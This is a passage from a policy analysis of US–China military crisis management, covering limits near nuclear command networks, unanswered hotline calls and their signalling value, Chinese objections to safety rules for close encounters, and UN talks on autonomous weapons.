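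Under limits near nuclear command, the United States and China could promise to keep hackers and AI agents out of the networks that carry launch orders, and underwater drones out of agreed submarine patrol areas. Of the five measures, only this one could clearly help both crisis stability and arms-race stability, because it would ease the fear behind China's new silos and its interest in launching on warning.

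Such limits are also the hardest to get. The United States would have to give up some of its ability to follow Chinese submarines, and intrusions into a network are easy to deny. China may also use some of the same command networks for nuclear and conventional missiles. To mark the nuclear ones as off limits, it would have to tell the United States where they are.

The two governments would give up almost nothing by agreeing on shared definitions, which would make the other four measures easier to write. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. The governments could begin with a dozen invented cases, such as the Australian one with the country changed, and each say whether it would expect a call.

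### Whether anyone would answer

Sceptics can find plenty of evidence in China's record. The two countries' leaders have had a direct telephone line since 1998, and their defence ministries have had one since 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

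On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry said five days later that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment worked, and the refusal was a way of showing anger. Military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met that November.

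An AI channel could fail for the same reason. Chinese officials may also hesitate to speak before the top leadership has settled on a position, which can take longer than a crisis allows.

China has taken at least one important call of this kind. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him that none was coming. The Chinese fear was an early stage of what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The Soviet hotline served a similar purpose in 1967, after Israel attacked an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the scene were only going to help the crew. In both cases the caller was offering reassurance. In 2023, by contrast, Washington called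 just after shooting down a Chinese balloon, which may be closer to the usual situation in a crisis.

An unanswered call can also raise fears of an attack, especially when both sides have come to rely on the channel. In the earlier example, American officials estimated after an alert that there was a 32 per cent chance China was about to attack. If a Chinese government with no plan to attack would answer a call nine times in ten, and one preparing to attack would answer half the time, an answer would lower the estimate to 21 per cent, but silence would raise it to 70 per cent. If Beijing instead usually ignored calls, answering one in five when it had no plan to attack and one in ten when it did, silence would raise the estimate only to 35 per cent.

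There is an argument for giving a US–China crisis channel a simple daily routine. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking". Operators of the US–Soviet hotline exchanged test messages around the clock, so they would have noticed a broken link quickly. A duty officer in Beijing could have standing permission to confirm receipt of a message and pass on basic facts, such as whether a drone had lost contact. Leaders could then take as long as they liked over the political reply.

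### A seat belt for a speeding driver

Chinese officials object to many of these measures. They believe American ships and aircraft cause the danger by operating so close to China, and that rules making those operations safer will encourage more of them. They compare American "guardrails" to a seat belt for someone who intends to speed. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

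Rules that make encounters safer could raise the total risk of collision by encouraging more encounters, but the increase would have to be large. If new rules halve the chance that an encounter ends in a collision, the total risk rises only if the number of encounters more than doubles. That seems unlikely for crewed patrols, which are expensive and serve intelligence needs that a safety rule does not change. It is more plausible for cheap drones. The United States could send ten drones where it now sends one aircraft, and Beijing could reasonably fear that agreed rules would make their presence look normal.

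Beijing has also used risk deliberately. The Pentagon counted more than 180 dangerous Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade, even though the 2014 and 2015 rules were in force. If danger discourages American patrols, China has a reason to preserve it. That reason applies mostly to rules for encounters and to marking. It hardly applies to shared definitions, and limits near nuclear command would restrain the American operations that worry China. Beijing might find those two measures the easiest to accept, and some Chinese experts, such as Xiao, already favour practical cooperation alongside competition.

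### Rules from the United Nations

The two governments will also meet in UN talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on these weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

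China is more comfortable with this forum. In September its foreign ministry repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua. China has also supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defined them very narrowly. A weapon had to be impossible to stop once started, among other things, and no sensible military would want that. The conference works by consensus, so either country can block a text that restricts drones it plans to build.

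If the UN experts agree on what human control of a weapon requires, Washington and Beijing could still use that wording to clarify the Shenzhen agreement. The UN rules are unlikely to cover decision-support software such as Maven. If the experts use all their time, the rules can't arrive before late 2028, and the two governments would have to rely on existing telephone lines in any crisis before then.
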